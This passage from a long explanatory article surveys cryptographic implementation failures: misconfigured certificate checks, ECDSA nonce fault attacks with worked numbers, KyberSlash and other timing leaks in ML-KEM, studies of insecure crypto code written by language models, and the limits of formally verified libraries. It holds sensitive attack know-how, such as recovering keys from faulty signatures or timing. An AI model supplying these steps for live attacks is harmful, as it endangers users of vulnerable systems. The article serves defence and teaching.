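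The underlying TLS libraries were mostly correct, but developers had misunderstood their settings. In the networking library cURL, one option controls whether the name in the certificate must match the server's name. The right value was 2, while 1 required only that the certificate contain some name. Amazon's developers set the option to "true", which the programming language converted to 1, disabling the check they meant to enable. PayPal's developers made the same mistake while fixing an earlier one.

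Georgiev and colleagues blamed the design of the libraries, which exposed details of the protocol when developers only wanted a private connection to the right server. They called cURL's interface "almost perversely bad". Stenberg (2012), cURL's lead developer, replied on a mailing list that this one option had prompted the remark. cURL later returned an error for the value 1, and since 2019 it has treated 1 the same as 2.

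### Are simpler libraries enough?

In 2017 Yasemin Acar and colleagues tested whether better libraries lead to safer code. For *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, they recruited 256 Python developers from the code-sharing site GitHub and gave each of them one of five cryptographic libraries. The developers attempted common tasks such as encrypting data and generating keys.

Libraries with fewer choices prevented insecure settings. But some of the simpler libraries had poor documentation and no code examples, or offered no help with related tasks such as storing a key safely, and their users struggled to write code that worked and was secure. Good documentation and examples helped developers finish the tasks with more complicated libraries, though their code was no more secure. In about 20% of the tasks for which developers wrote working code, they wrongly believed the code was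 secure.

Misuse persists partly because a constant salt or a missing certificate check causes no visible error. Georgiev and colleagues thought proper testing during development would have caught most of the flaws they found.

### Designs that tolerate mistakes

Nonce-misuse-resistant encryption limits the damage from a repeated nonce. In 2006 Phillip Rogaway and Thomas Shrimpton proposed SIV, which AES-GCM-SIV adapts. The sender computes the tag from the key, the nonce and the whole message, then uses it as the starting value for counter mode. Two different messages almost certainly get different tags, and therefore different pseudorandom streams, even if they have the same nonce. An attacker who sees a repeated nonce learns only whether the two messages were identical.

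This design is slower and uses more memory, because the sender has to read the whole message before encrypting any of it. The receiver also has to decrypt before checking the tag, and must not release the result until the check succeeds. The design doesn't prevent implementation flaws either, such as the 2026 bug with empty messages in OpenSSL's code for AES-SIV and AES-GCM-SIV.

Deterministic signatures remove the need for random numbers when signing. Thomas Pornin's 2013 standard computes ECDSA's nonce from the private key and the message, so different messages get different, unpredictable nonces even on a device with no working random number generator. Ed25519, a signature scheme newer than ECDSA, does something similar.

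But deterministic signatures are easier to attack by causing faults, because a device that signs the same message twice uses the same nonce twice. In the small example above, suppose the device signs the second message again and the attacker disturbs the calculation of kP, so that r comes out as 4 instead of 9. The device then releases s = 18. The attacker now has 6k = 5 + 9d from the correct signature and 18k = 5 + 4d from the faulty one, and solving them again gives k = 5 and d = 7. If the device had used a fresh random nonce, the two equations would have had three unknowns.

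In 2018 Damian Poddebniak and colleagues analysed such attacks on deterministic ECDSA and on the family of schemes that includes Ed25519. They found that TLS and SSH were not vulnerable, because an attacker cannot make a server sign the same data twice. Designers can get most of both benefits by computing the nonce from the private key, the message and some fresh randomness. Different messages then get different nonces even if the random number generator fails, and signing a message again gives a new nonce as long as the generator works.

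### Code written by language models

Language models have learned from public code that contains many of these mistakes. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) asked two models to write Java programs for 12 security tasks, such as encrypting data, deriving a key from a password and checking a certificate. Of the programs that compiled and used the required library, 58.5% of Llama-3.3-70B's and 36.6% of GPT-5.5's contained misuse. In 2024, Mousavi and colleagues found misuse in about 70% of the programs ChatGPT wrote for a larger set of tasks that included these 12.

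*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported higher rates for Python. It tested seven models on 450 prompts and used another model, GPT-4o, to look for 58 kinds of flaw. The share of answers with at least one flaw ranged from 56.0% for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model, to 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates depend heavily on the method. A third of the prompts encouraged an insecure choice, and GPT-4o counted missing precautions as flaws. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 86% of GPT-4o's judgements were correct.

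In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder a narrower task, which was to write programs that encrypt and decrypt with one of two authenticated ciphers. Only 56 of the 240 programs compiled. One of these contained a fixed key, and another generated a nonce properly but used it for two messages. The Rust compiler checks that a nonce has the right length, but it cannot detect whether a program has used it before. In 32 of the 56 programs, an error during encryption or decryption would cause a crash.

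Asking for secure code helped GPT-5.5 more than most models. Lu and colleagues found that a general instruction to avoid insecure and outdated methods lowered its misuse rate by 18.9 percentage points and Llama's by 5.2. When they gave GPT-5.5 descriptions of specific mistakes, they found no misuse in 1,016 valid programs, but the descriptions came from the same list they used to grade the code. In the *CIPHER* tests, detailed security requirements reduced the average rate only from 74.2% to 71.7%. The models often avoided the mistake that the prompt mentioned but made a different one.

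Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity while it writes, without changing the prompt or retraining it. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) compared five small open models' internal activity on secure and insecure versions of the same programs. They extracted a common pattern from the differences and added it to the models' activity as they wrote new code. This raised the share of secure choices by 5 to 15 percentage points.

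### Do newer models make fewer mistakes?

The Java results suggest that newer models do better, but *CIPHER* shows no such pattern, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than much older and smaller models. Studies of security in general also disagree. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found more vulnerabilities in code from GPT-4o and Llama 3 than in code from their predecessors, but warned that other differences between the models might explain this.

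The best evidence comes from *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), which tested 32 models from seven families over three releases each. In every family, the newest flagship produced secure, working code more often than the first. For OpenAI, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell from 30% with GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Every family still produced some such programs, and some newer models made mistakes that earlier ones had avoided.

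Coding agents still often write insecure code on larger tasks. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six agents 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, without mentioning security. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of tasks, but the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in only 25.1%. Few of these vulnerabilities involve cryptography, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult ones. The cryptographic studies tested older models on short programs, mostly without letting them run and revise their code, so they are weak evidence of how often today's agents misuse cryptography.

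Library design affects models much as it affects people. In one task, Santos de Moura and colleagues had 32 models write programs to check a signed login token. Of the working programs, 73% of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4% of those in Python. The insecure programs that the researchers inspected used the right key but accepted whichever algorithm the token specified. Python's library returns an error unless the programmer names the algorithm, so almost every Python program named one.

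## How did side channels affect post-quantum standards?

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve schemes such as ECDSA. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a competition to find replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. By then, developers had 20 years of published timing attacks to learn from. In 2022 NIST chose Kyber for agreeing on keys, along with three signature schemes, and in 2024 it standardised Kyber as ML-KEM. Kyber's designers wrote their official code without branches or memory addresses that depended on secrets, but researchers still found three timing leaks in it between late 2023 and mid-2024.

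### How ML-KEM hides a message

ML-KEM is a key encapsulation mechanism. The sender encrypts a random 256-bit message with the receiver's public key, and both sides derive a shared key from that message.

The arithmetic is modulo 3329. In a version with single numbers, the receiver picks a small secret s and publishes a random number A together with t = As + e, where e is a small random error. Without the error, anyone could solve for s. To encrypt one bit, the sender picks small random numbers r, e₁ and e₂ and sends

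u = Ar + e₁

v = tr + e₂ + 1665 × bit

The receiver calculates v − su. The large terms cancel, leaving 1665 × bit plus a small error. Since 1665 is about half of 3329, the receiver reads a result near 1665 as a 1 and a result near 0 or 3329 as a 0.

For example, if A = 1000, s = 2 and e = 1, then t = 2001. To send a 1 with r = 1, e₁ = −1 and e₂ = 2, the sender calculates u = 999 and v = 339. The receiver calculates 339 − 2 × 999 = −1659, which is 1670 modulo 3329, and reads it as a 1. Anyone could guess a secret this small. ML-KEM replaces the single numbers with lists of polynomials, so the secret has between 512 and 1,024 small coefficients.

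### The Fujisaki-Okamoto transform

This basic scheme only aims to resist chosen-plaintext attacks. An attacker who can get altered ciphertexts decrypted can work out the secret one coefficient at a time. One such ciphertext makes the receiver calculate 937 − 207s for a coefficient s that the attacker chooses:

| Secret coefficient s | 937 − 207s | Bit the receiver reads |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1351 | 1 |
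| −1 | 1144 | 1 |
| 0 | 937 | 1 |
| 1 | 730 | 0 |
| 2 | 523 | 0 |

The bit changes because 833 is the smallest value that the receiver reads as a 1. A few more ciphertexts with other numbers identify s exactly.

ML-KEM prevents this with a version of the Fujisaki-Okamoto transform, a general method for turning a scheme that resists chosen-plaintext attacks into one that resists chosen-ciphertext attacks:

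1. The sender derives all the random numbers for encryption from a hash of the message and the public key, so each message has only one valid ciphertext.
2. The receiver decrypts the ciphertext, derives the same random numbers from the result, and encrypts it again.
3. If the new ciphertext matches the one that arrived, the receiver derives the shared key from the message. Otherwise, the receiver derives a fake key from a stored secret and the ciphertext.

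ML-KEM re-encrypts the decrypted message and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. If an attacker has altered the ciphertext, the comparison fails and ML-KEM returns a fake key, which the attacker cannot tell from a real one. Implementers of TLS 1.2 servers tried a similar defence against Bleichenbacher's attack by continuing the handshake with a random secret. In ML-KEM, substituting the fake key is part of the scheme, and the security proof covers it.

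The receiver still has to decrypt the altered ciphertext before rejecting it. In the security model, the attacker sees only the final key, but on a real device they may also be able to measure the time and power used to encrypt the decrypted message again. Changing one bit of that message changes the whole hash, which changes all the random numbers and the calculations that use them. If an attacker can distinguish these calculations for two possible messages, they learn which one the receiver decrypted, and so recover the bit that the transform was supposed to hide. Rei Ueno and colleagues called this the "curse of re-encryption" in the title of a 2022 paper.

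### KyberSlash

To turn a value t into a bit, the official code calculated (2t + 1664) / 3329, rounded down, and kept the last binary digit. Many processors take longer to divide some numbers than others. Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication, so a programmer who checked the compiled program might have found nothing wrong. But the GCC compiler often kept the division when set to make the program as small as possible, a common setting for small devices.

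*KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kocher's 1996 paper had already listed division and compiler optimisations as sources of timing leaks.

Goutam Tamvada, Franziskus Kiefer and Karthikeyan Bhargavan found the division in late 2023, while trying to prove that their own Kyber code did not leak secrets. They told Kyber's designers, who fixed the official code but did not announce the problem. About two weeks later, Bernstein (2023) independently reported it on NIST's public mailing list in *variable-time Kyber ref software*. Other programmers had already copied the calculation into Go, C++, Rust and Java libraries.

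On a Raspberry Pi 2, the division took about 20 processor cycles longer once t reached 833, the same value at which the decrypted bit changes to 1. Bernstein and colleagues built a ciphertext for which one of the 256 values of t was 208 − 72s. The division was slow only if s was 3, because t was then −8, or 3321 modulo 3329. For any other possible s, t was between 64 and 424.

Prasanna Ravi and Matthias Kannwischer were working on an attack like this when they noticed the same division in the encryption code that compresses the ciphertext. Ravi (2023) suggested in *New Vulnerability Announcement on Variable Time Kyber Implementations* that developers had overlooked it because a ciphertext is normally public. During decryption, however, the receiver encrypts the message again, and that second ciphertext has to stay secret. Tamvada's team had made the same mistake by labelling these re-encrypted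 ciphertexts as public, so their proof tool accepted the division until they corrected the label.

Researchers call the two leaks KyberSlash1 and KyberSlash2. Bernstein and colleagues recovered complete keys with both:

| Leak | Processor | Decryptions timed | Duration | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KyberSlash1 | Raspberry Pi 2 | Up to 1,835,008 | 2–4 hours | 10 of 10 |
| KyberSlash2 | Cortex-M4 microcontroller, timing itself | 6,144 | About 4 minutes | 10 of 10 |
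| KyberSlash2 | Cortex-M4, timed by a second device | 24,576 | About 20 minutes | 10 of 10 |
| KyberSlash2 | Cortex-A55, used in smartphones | 36,864,000 | Not reported | 1 of 1 |

These conditions favoured the attacker. On the Raspberry Pi, the attacking program ran on the same processor as the victim, and a cable connected the two microcontrollers.

Kyber's designers had also published a faster version for Intel-type processors, which used multiplication instead of division and appeared safe. Bernstein quotes an engineer who deployed a slower version because of worries about implementation mistakes in the fast one.

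To look for similar leaks elsewhere, Bernstein and colleagues extended TIMECOP, which had checked only branches and memory addresses, to report divisions of secret values. They ran it for 87 minutes on more than 1,200 cryptographic implementations intended to avoid the first two kinds of leak. Kyber's code had been corrected by then, and the scan found secret divisions only in New Hope, an ancestor of Kyber. A wider scan of key encapsulation mechanisms flagged 556 lines of code in 139 implementations, but the researchers did not work out how many of these an attacker could exploit.

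The comparison at the end of decryption can leak information too. In January 2024 Rod Chapman, who was writing a new ML-KEM implementation, asked on the mailing list whether the comparison could stop at the first byte that differed. Ravi replied that it could not. If an altered ciphertext decrypts to the message the attacker expects, the re-encrypted ciphertext matches it up to the altered part. Otherwise, the two almost certainly differ from the start, so the comparison ends sooner. Qian Guo, Thomas Johansson and Alexander Nilsson had exploited this timing difference in 2020 against FrodoKEM, another candidate in NIST's competition.

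### A branch added by the compiler

The third leak appeared after the KyberSlash fixes. During encryption, the code turns each message bit into 0 or 1665. Kyber's designers had used a mask to avoid a branch, but at several common settings, versions 15 to 18 of the Clang compiler replaced the mask with a branch on the secret bit.

Purnal (2024), in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation*, recovered a key for ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, in under 10 minutes on a laptop. The attack used only the total time of each decryption, which takes more than 100,000 processor cycles. According to PQShield, where Purnal worked, Kyber's designers fixed the leak by moving the selection into a separate file, where Clang could not determine that the mask had only two possible values. Bernstein warned that a compiler that optimises several files together might undo this fix,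 and recommended combining the mask with a zero that the compiler must treat as unpredictable.

### Power attacks and the signature schemes

Masking can protect Kyber against power analysis on smart cards and similar devices, but the protection depends on the chip. The program in Gourjon's example of two processors was masked Kyber.

Adding shares may not help much on a chip with little noise. In 2022 Elena Dubrova and colleagues trained neural networks to attack masked Kyber on a Cortex-M4, the type of processor that Belaïd and colleagues tested. The networks recovered a message bit from side-channel measurements with more than 99% probability, even when the program split each secret into six shares.

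The signature schemes raise other problems. ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, creates a possible signature, discards it if it would reveal information about the private key, and tries again. The number of attempts can safely be public, but the discarded signatures must stay secret. Falcon, which NIST also chose in 2022, uses floating-point arithmetic to draw random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. This is hard to mask or to do in constant time.

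### What NIST asked for

In its 2016 call for proposals, NIST preferred schemes that developers could protect from side-channel attacks with little overhead. Bernstein and colleagues describe Kyber's vulnerability to such attacks as a key focus of the evaluation.

The ML-KEM standard mainly specifies which outputs a program must produce, and code with the KyberSlash division produced the correct outputs. During the 2023 discussion, Filippo Valsorda, who had written a Go implementation, wanted the standard to explain how to perform the compression step. Bernstein agreed that developers needed guidance but preferred a separate document that NIST could update more easily. The final standard requires programs to keep the result of the ciphertext comparison secret.

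NIST leaves side-channel testing to FIPS 140-3. In the same discussion, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen said NIST had intended for more than ten years to cover timing attacks there, at least at the higher security levels. As of December 2023, it had not approved the reference to the test methods. Saarinen expected laboratories working under Common Criteria to catch a leak like KyberSlash. That may be optimistic, since the timing flaw in Infineon's chips went undetected through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations.

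### HAWK and a mathematical weakness

The signature scheme HAWK failed for a different reason. It was one of nine candidates in the third round of a further NIST competition, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this type of cryptography.

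HAWK's security depends on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. Claude found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Straznickas and Weis (2026) prove in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that an attacker can use this symmetry to recover a key by finding shortest vectors, the smallest steps between grid points, in lattices of n/2 + 1 dimensions. This problem gets exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the estimated work needed to find a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would have removed much of its appeal.

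Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026).

HAWK's underlying problem was easier to solve than its designers believed, so constant-time code would not have protected it. Developers could fix KyberSlash by replacing a few divisions, without changing the standard or the size of the keys. However, KyberSlash was found more than a year after NIST had chosen Kyber, when many libraries already contained the vulnerable code, whereas HAWK had not yet been deployed when its weakness was found.

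### The rush to migrate

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency said AI companies had made discoveries that affected some cryptographic systems in use, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). Eight large technology companies supported faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

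Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

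Faster migration gives researchers less time to attack new code before it is in many products. Fixes may also take years to reach those products. Bernstein cites a survey of 1,703 software projects, 89% of which contained open-source code more than four years out of date.

A timing leak in ML-KEM is usually less dangerous than a mathematical break in the algorithm it replaces. The KyberSlash attacks needed thousands of decryptions with the same key, while web browsers normally create a new key for each connection. A mathematical break could expose past traffic to anyone who had recorded it. Timing leaks matter most for devices that keep one key for years and let an attacker query them repeatedly.

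Otto (2026) argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness now depends less on trust in any particular algorithm than on agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly. Products that can change algorithms through software updates can usually receive fixes for timing leaks the same way, unlike older YubiKeys.

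## Can machine-checked code close the gap?

The team that first noticed KyberSlash was trying to prove that its own code leaked no secrets. Researchers write such proofs in a formal language, such as F*, Rocq or Lean, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step. Because these proofs are about actual code, they can close part of the gap between a security theorem and the system in use. But every such project has a verification boundary between the code that the proofs cover and the code that developers trust without proof. Researchers have found serious flaws on both sides of that boundary.

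### What the proofs cover

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a member of the KyberSlash team, is chief research scientist at Cryspen, the company that develops verified cryptographic software. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, sorts most bugs in libraries like OpenSSL into three groups. A different kind of proof can rule out each group:

| Property | What the proof shows | Example of a bug it rules out |
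|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for its data | Heartbleed |
| Functional correctness | For every input, the program returns the result that its specification requires | A lost carry in arithmetic on large numbers |
| Secret independence | No branch or memory address depends on a secret | AES table lookups that leak through the cache |

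For the second property, developers first write a specification that is short and simple but may be slow. Multiplying two numbers modulo a prime, for example, takes one line in a specification, while fast code splits each number into pieces, multiplies the pieces separately and carries between them. If a programmer forgets a carry that matters for only one input in 2⁶⁴, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but the proof that the fast code matches the specification will fail.

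The French research institute Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University developed the HACL* library, and Firefox and Linux use its code. Its developers wrote and verified 245,000 lines of F*, which a tool called KaRaMeL translates into 135,000 lines of C. Another 1,800 lines of C, known as stubs, handle differences between platforms and have no proofs. Bhargavan reports that in nine years the project found two errors in its specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Bugs in the stubs were more common, although the stubs make up little more than 1% of the C code. Some of these bugs put bytes in the wrong order on types of computer the developers had not tested.

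The proofs apply to the F* program, so users still have to trust F*, KaRaMeL, the C compiler and any system libraries that the code calls. That trust has already proved misplaced once, when LLVM compiled constant-time source into code that branched on secrets.

### Flaws in unverified code

Cryspen's newer library, libcrux, combines HACL* code with versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA written directly in Rust, a memory-safe language. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that its ML-DSA code generated different public keys from the same seed on two computers. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) traces the problem to an unverified substitute for a processor instruction that speeds up the hash function SHA-3. On processors without that instruction, the substitute passed on incorrect values, which corrupted the hashes.

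Nadim Kobeissi, who had earlier analysed the Selfie attack, looked for more flaws. He is a researcher at Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen flaws in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in verified specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

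Another flaw could make nonces repeat. Hpke-rs encrypts a series of messages under one key and uses a counter to give each message its own nonce. The standard lets the counter run to 2⁹⁶ − 1, and hpke-rs checked for that limit. But it stored the counter as a 32-bit number, so after about 4.3 billion messages the counter would go back to zero without triggering the check. By default, Rust programs built for release don't stop when a number overflows, though those built for testing do. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) calls the flaw critical and objects to Cryspen's medium severity rating. Cryspen's rating seems fairer, since few applications would send that many messages under one key.

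In a third case, libcrux's verified AES-GCM code correctly returned an error when a message had a bad tag, but the unverified function that called it crashed the program. An attacker could trigger the crash with a single malformed message. The right error handling was already in the file, but a programmer had disabled it.

Kobeissi sorts the flaws into five types of failure at the verification boundary and finds the same types in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed considerably in how systematically they documented what their proofs covered and in whether their automated builds ran those proofs.

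### Bhargavan's reply and the later findings

Bhargavan replied on 12 February 2026, a week after Symbolic Software's first post, acknowledging that verified libraries can have bugs and that Cryspen had repeatedly seen them in wrappers and platform-specific code. Bhargavan described libcrux as a young, pre-release library that was only partly verified, and offered no guarantee that the compiled code resisted side channels. But Bhargavan also wrote that large verified components had stayed free of bugs and that nobody had yet found one in libcrux's verified code.

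Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported three bugs that same day. A fourth, in the specification of multiplication for ML-DSA, followed.

The first concerned ML-KEM, which compresses numbers to make ciphertexts shorter. To decompress a d-bit number y, a program multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually do this by adding half the divisor and then rounding down, so the right amount to add is 2ᵈ⁻¹. Libcrux's specification added 1664, which is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3329. With d = 1, which ML-KEM uses for message bits, the results are:

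| Message bit | Libcrux's specification: (3329 × bit + 1664) / 2 | Correct formula: (3329 × bit + 1) / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 2496 | 1665 |

The Rust code used the correct formula, so any attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed. But libcrux's build settings made F* accept that module's claims without checking them. The encryption specification also left out a conversion between two ways of representing polynomials, and the same settings hid that error.

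The third error was a false statement in a proof that a function for reading 12-bit numbers (0 to 4095) returns only values that fit in one bit. A developer had apparently copied the statement from the one-bit version of the function. F* skipped this module by default because the module's proofs were slow to check, although Libcrux's documentation listed it as fully verified. Symbolic Software found no automated build that turned the check on.

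None of these three errors made the running code wrong, but they contradict Bhargavan's statement that every change had to pass verification again before developers merged it. Users who relied on the documentation were trusting proofs that the project's automated builds had never run.

In March, Symbolic Software reported five more bugs in other Cryspen projects. One library rejected about 75% of valid ECDSA signatures. Each signature contains two 32-byte numbers, and the standard format puts an extra zero byte in front of any number whose first bit is 1. The library rejected 33-byte numbers, so it accepted a signature only if both numbers started with a 0 bit, which happens about 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). Another project, Bertie, was a TLS 1.3 implementation that researchers had used in formal verification work. It accepted any server certificate, including one made by an attacker, as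 long as the server held the matching private key.

The two sides also argued about how Cryspen had handled the reports. Symbolic Software said that Cryspen had called the disclosures irresponsible and blocked it from Cryspen's code repositories. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

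### Does hax translate Rust correctly?

F* cannot read Rust, so Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate libcrux's Rust code into F*. The proofs are about the translation. Hax works in 35 steps, and nobody has proved that these steps preserve a program's meaning.

Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, tested this with five small programs. All five compiled, passed ordinary tests and went through hax without a warning, but each had a security gap that testing would not reveal. They relied on four weaknesses:

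| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| If a "while" loop has no stated limit on its repetitions, F* cannot use what happens inside the loop in a proof | ML-DSA keeps trying until a signature is safe to release, but F* cannot confirm this |
| Hax assumes that a program stops when a number overflows, but a released program carries on with a wrong number | ML-KEM arithmetic can go wrong without any error |
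| Developers can tell F* to accept a statement without proof | A false statement about one bit of an Ed25519 key contradicts the code, and from a contradiction F* can prove anything |
| F* has no definition of some basic operations, such as rotating the bits of a number | F* would accept a version of the ChaCha20 cipher that rotates by 15 bits instead of 16 |

Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) also describes what hax does well. F* checks real claims about ordinary arithmetic and loops with a fixed number of repetitions, and it rejects code that violates them. Only three of the five test programs passed F*'s full check. The other two, both with "while" loops, failed because of an unrelated limitation in F*. Projects that use hax commonly configure F* to accept such modules unchecked.

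The programs were demonstrations and do not show that libcrux contains the same mistakes. Unproved statements are among the easier weaknesses to manage, since they are a deliberate feature and a reviewer can search the code for them. The problem with loops is more worrying because the developer gets no warning, but Symbolic Software says a one-line change would fix the default setting. It told hax's maintainers before publishing. Fixing other gaps would require hax to work from a different internal form of the Rust program.

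Bhargavan's February reply had already listed hax and F* among the things users must trust. The disagreement is mostly about what "formally verified" leads users to believe when part of that trust is misplaced.

### A verified program that accepted false statements

Libcrux's code was correct despite the errors in its specification. In *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) found a worse case, in which a flawed formal model produced an insecure program.

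The program implemented a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it, called the witness. For example, someone could prove that they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. Such a system must be sound, meaning a dishonest prover cannot get a false statement accepted, and it must keep the witness secret. In 2023 a team that included Pereira published machine-checked proofs of both properties for the Line-Point Zero-Knowledge (LPZK) protocol. They used EasyCrypt, a tool for game-based security proofs, and generated the program from the verified model.

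Both guarantees failed. An attacker could make an honest verifier accept a false statement because the soundness proof was faulty. The model's definition of zero knowledge, taken from earlier work, was also too weak and allowed a verifier to recover the witness. EasyCrypt had accepted the proofs because a checker tests only whether conclusions follow from the definitions it receives. Oechsner and colleagues found a further gap in the 2022 pen-and-paper proof behind the EasyCrypt version, though whether it allows an attack depends on how one reads the protocol and its security claim.

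### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proofs like these took too much work for most projects. Bhargavan, in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, estimated that each verified component of a TLS library takes many PhD student-years, and that proving memory safety for C and assembly code takes 90% of the time. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make proofs much cheaper. A proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so a language model that makes mistakes can keep trying until a proof passes.

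Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work started from 239 fuzz tests, which run part of a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Claude had to prove that each compiled test program would finish normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Rocq checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

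The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian news site OpenNET. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The guarantee covers only the code that these tests reach, in single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running on a simplified model of Linux. It does not cover hardware faults or timing leaks. A program can also finish normally with the wrong answer, as Apple's software did when the "goto fail" bug made it skip a signature check. A proof that the software never crashes would not have ruled out that bug.

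Claude proved stronger properties for some programs. It showed that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matched a formal description of the language. That proof could not show whether the description was accurate, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the disagreements were known edge cases.

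In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used AI agents to verify libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol. The proofs connect the protocol's security to the machine code that runs it. They establish, among other things, that the protocol authenticates the people in a conversation and that someone who steals today's keys cannot read past messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines that nobody has proved correct: specifications, which people helped an agent write, and a formal description of the processor's instructions.

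Mistakes can still go unnoticed in those 26,000 lines. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the company Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that choosing the right model and specification is now harder than finding the proof. They describe a test in which an AI system had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 5 × 9 = 45. The system made x a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. A statement with an impossible condition is automatically true, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim.

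Tolmach and Klaus also cite a benchmark in which AI systems wrote formal models of real software. The formal models scored almost 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. When Claude had to model the Etcd database's version of the Raft protocol, it mostly reproduced the specification in the original Raft paper, which had little in common with Etcd's code.

### Which layers can proofs close?

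Proofs affect each of the six layers between a theorem and a running system differently:

| Layer | What a machine-checked proof can settle | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol on paper | Whether the security argument is valid | Whether the model includes everything that real attackers can do |
| Published standard | Whether code matches a formal version of the standard | Whether the formal version matches the published text |
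| Source code | Whether verified modules contain memory errors or return wrong results | Which modules the proofs cover, and whether anyone has run them |
| Compiled program | The same properties, if the proof is about machine code | Whether the description of the processor's instructions is right |
| Processor | Whether a program is safe if the chip leaks only what a stated model allows | Whether the real chip leaks more |
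| Calling application | Any rule that someone has specified, such as never repeating a nonce | Which rules to specify |

Machine-checked proofs can nearly close the gap at the source-code and compiled-program layers for the properties they state. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that proofs about machine code remove the need to trust the compiler or any formal model of the programming language. Models of the processor and operating system must still be trusted. Keles wants developers to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

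In the top two layers, proofs move the risk of error into the specification and security model. This still helps, because a specification is usually much shorter than the code and reviewers can concentrate on it. But one mistake there can undermine every proof that depends on it, as happened with LPZK.

Proofs have helped least with the processor and the calling application. Software proofs cannot show how much information a chip leaks, but developers can verify more of the application. The counter in hpke-rs was simple enough to verify, but someone would first have had to specify that its nonces must never repeat.

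## What has been proved about idealised AI systems?

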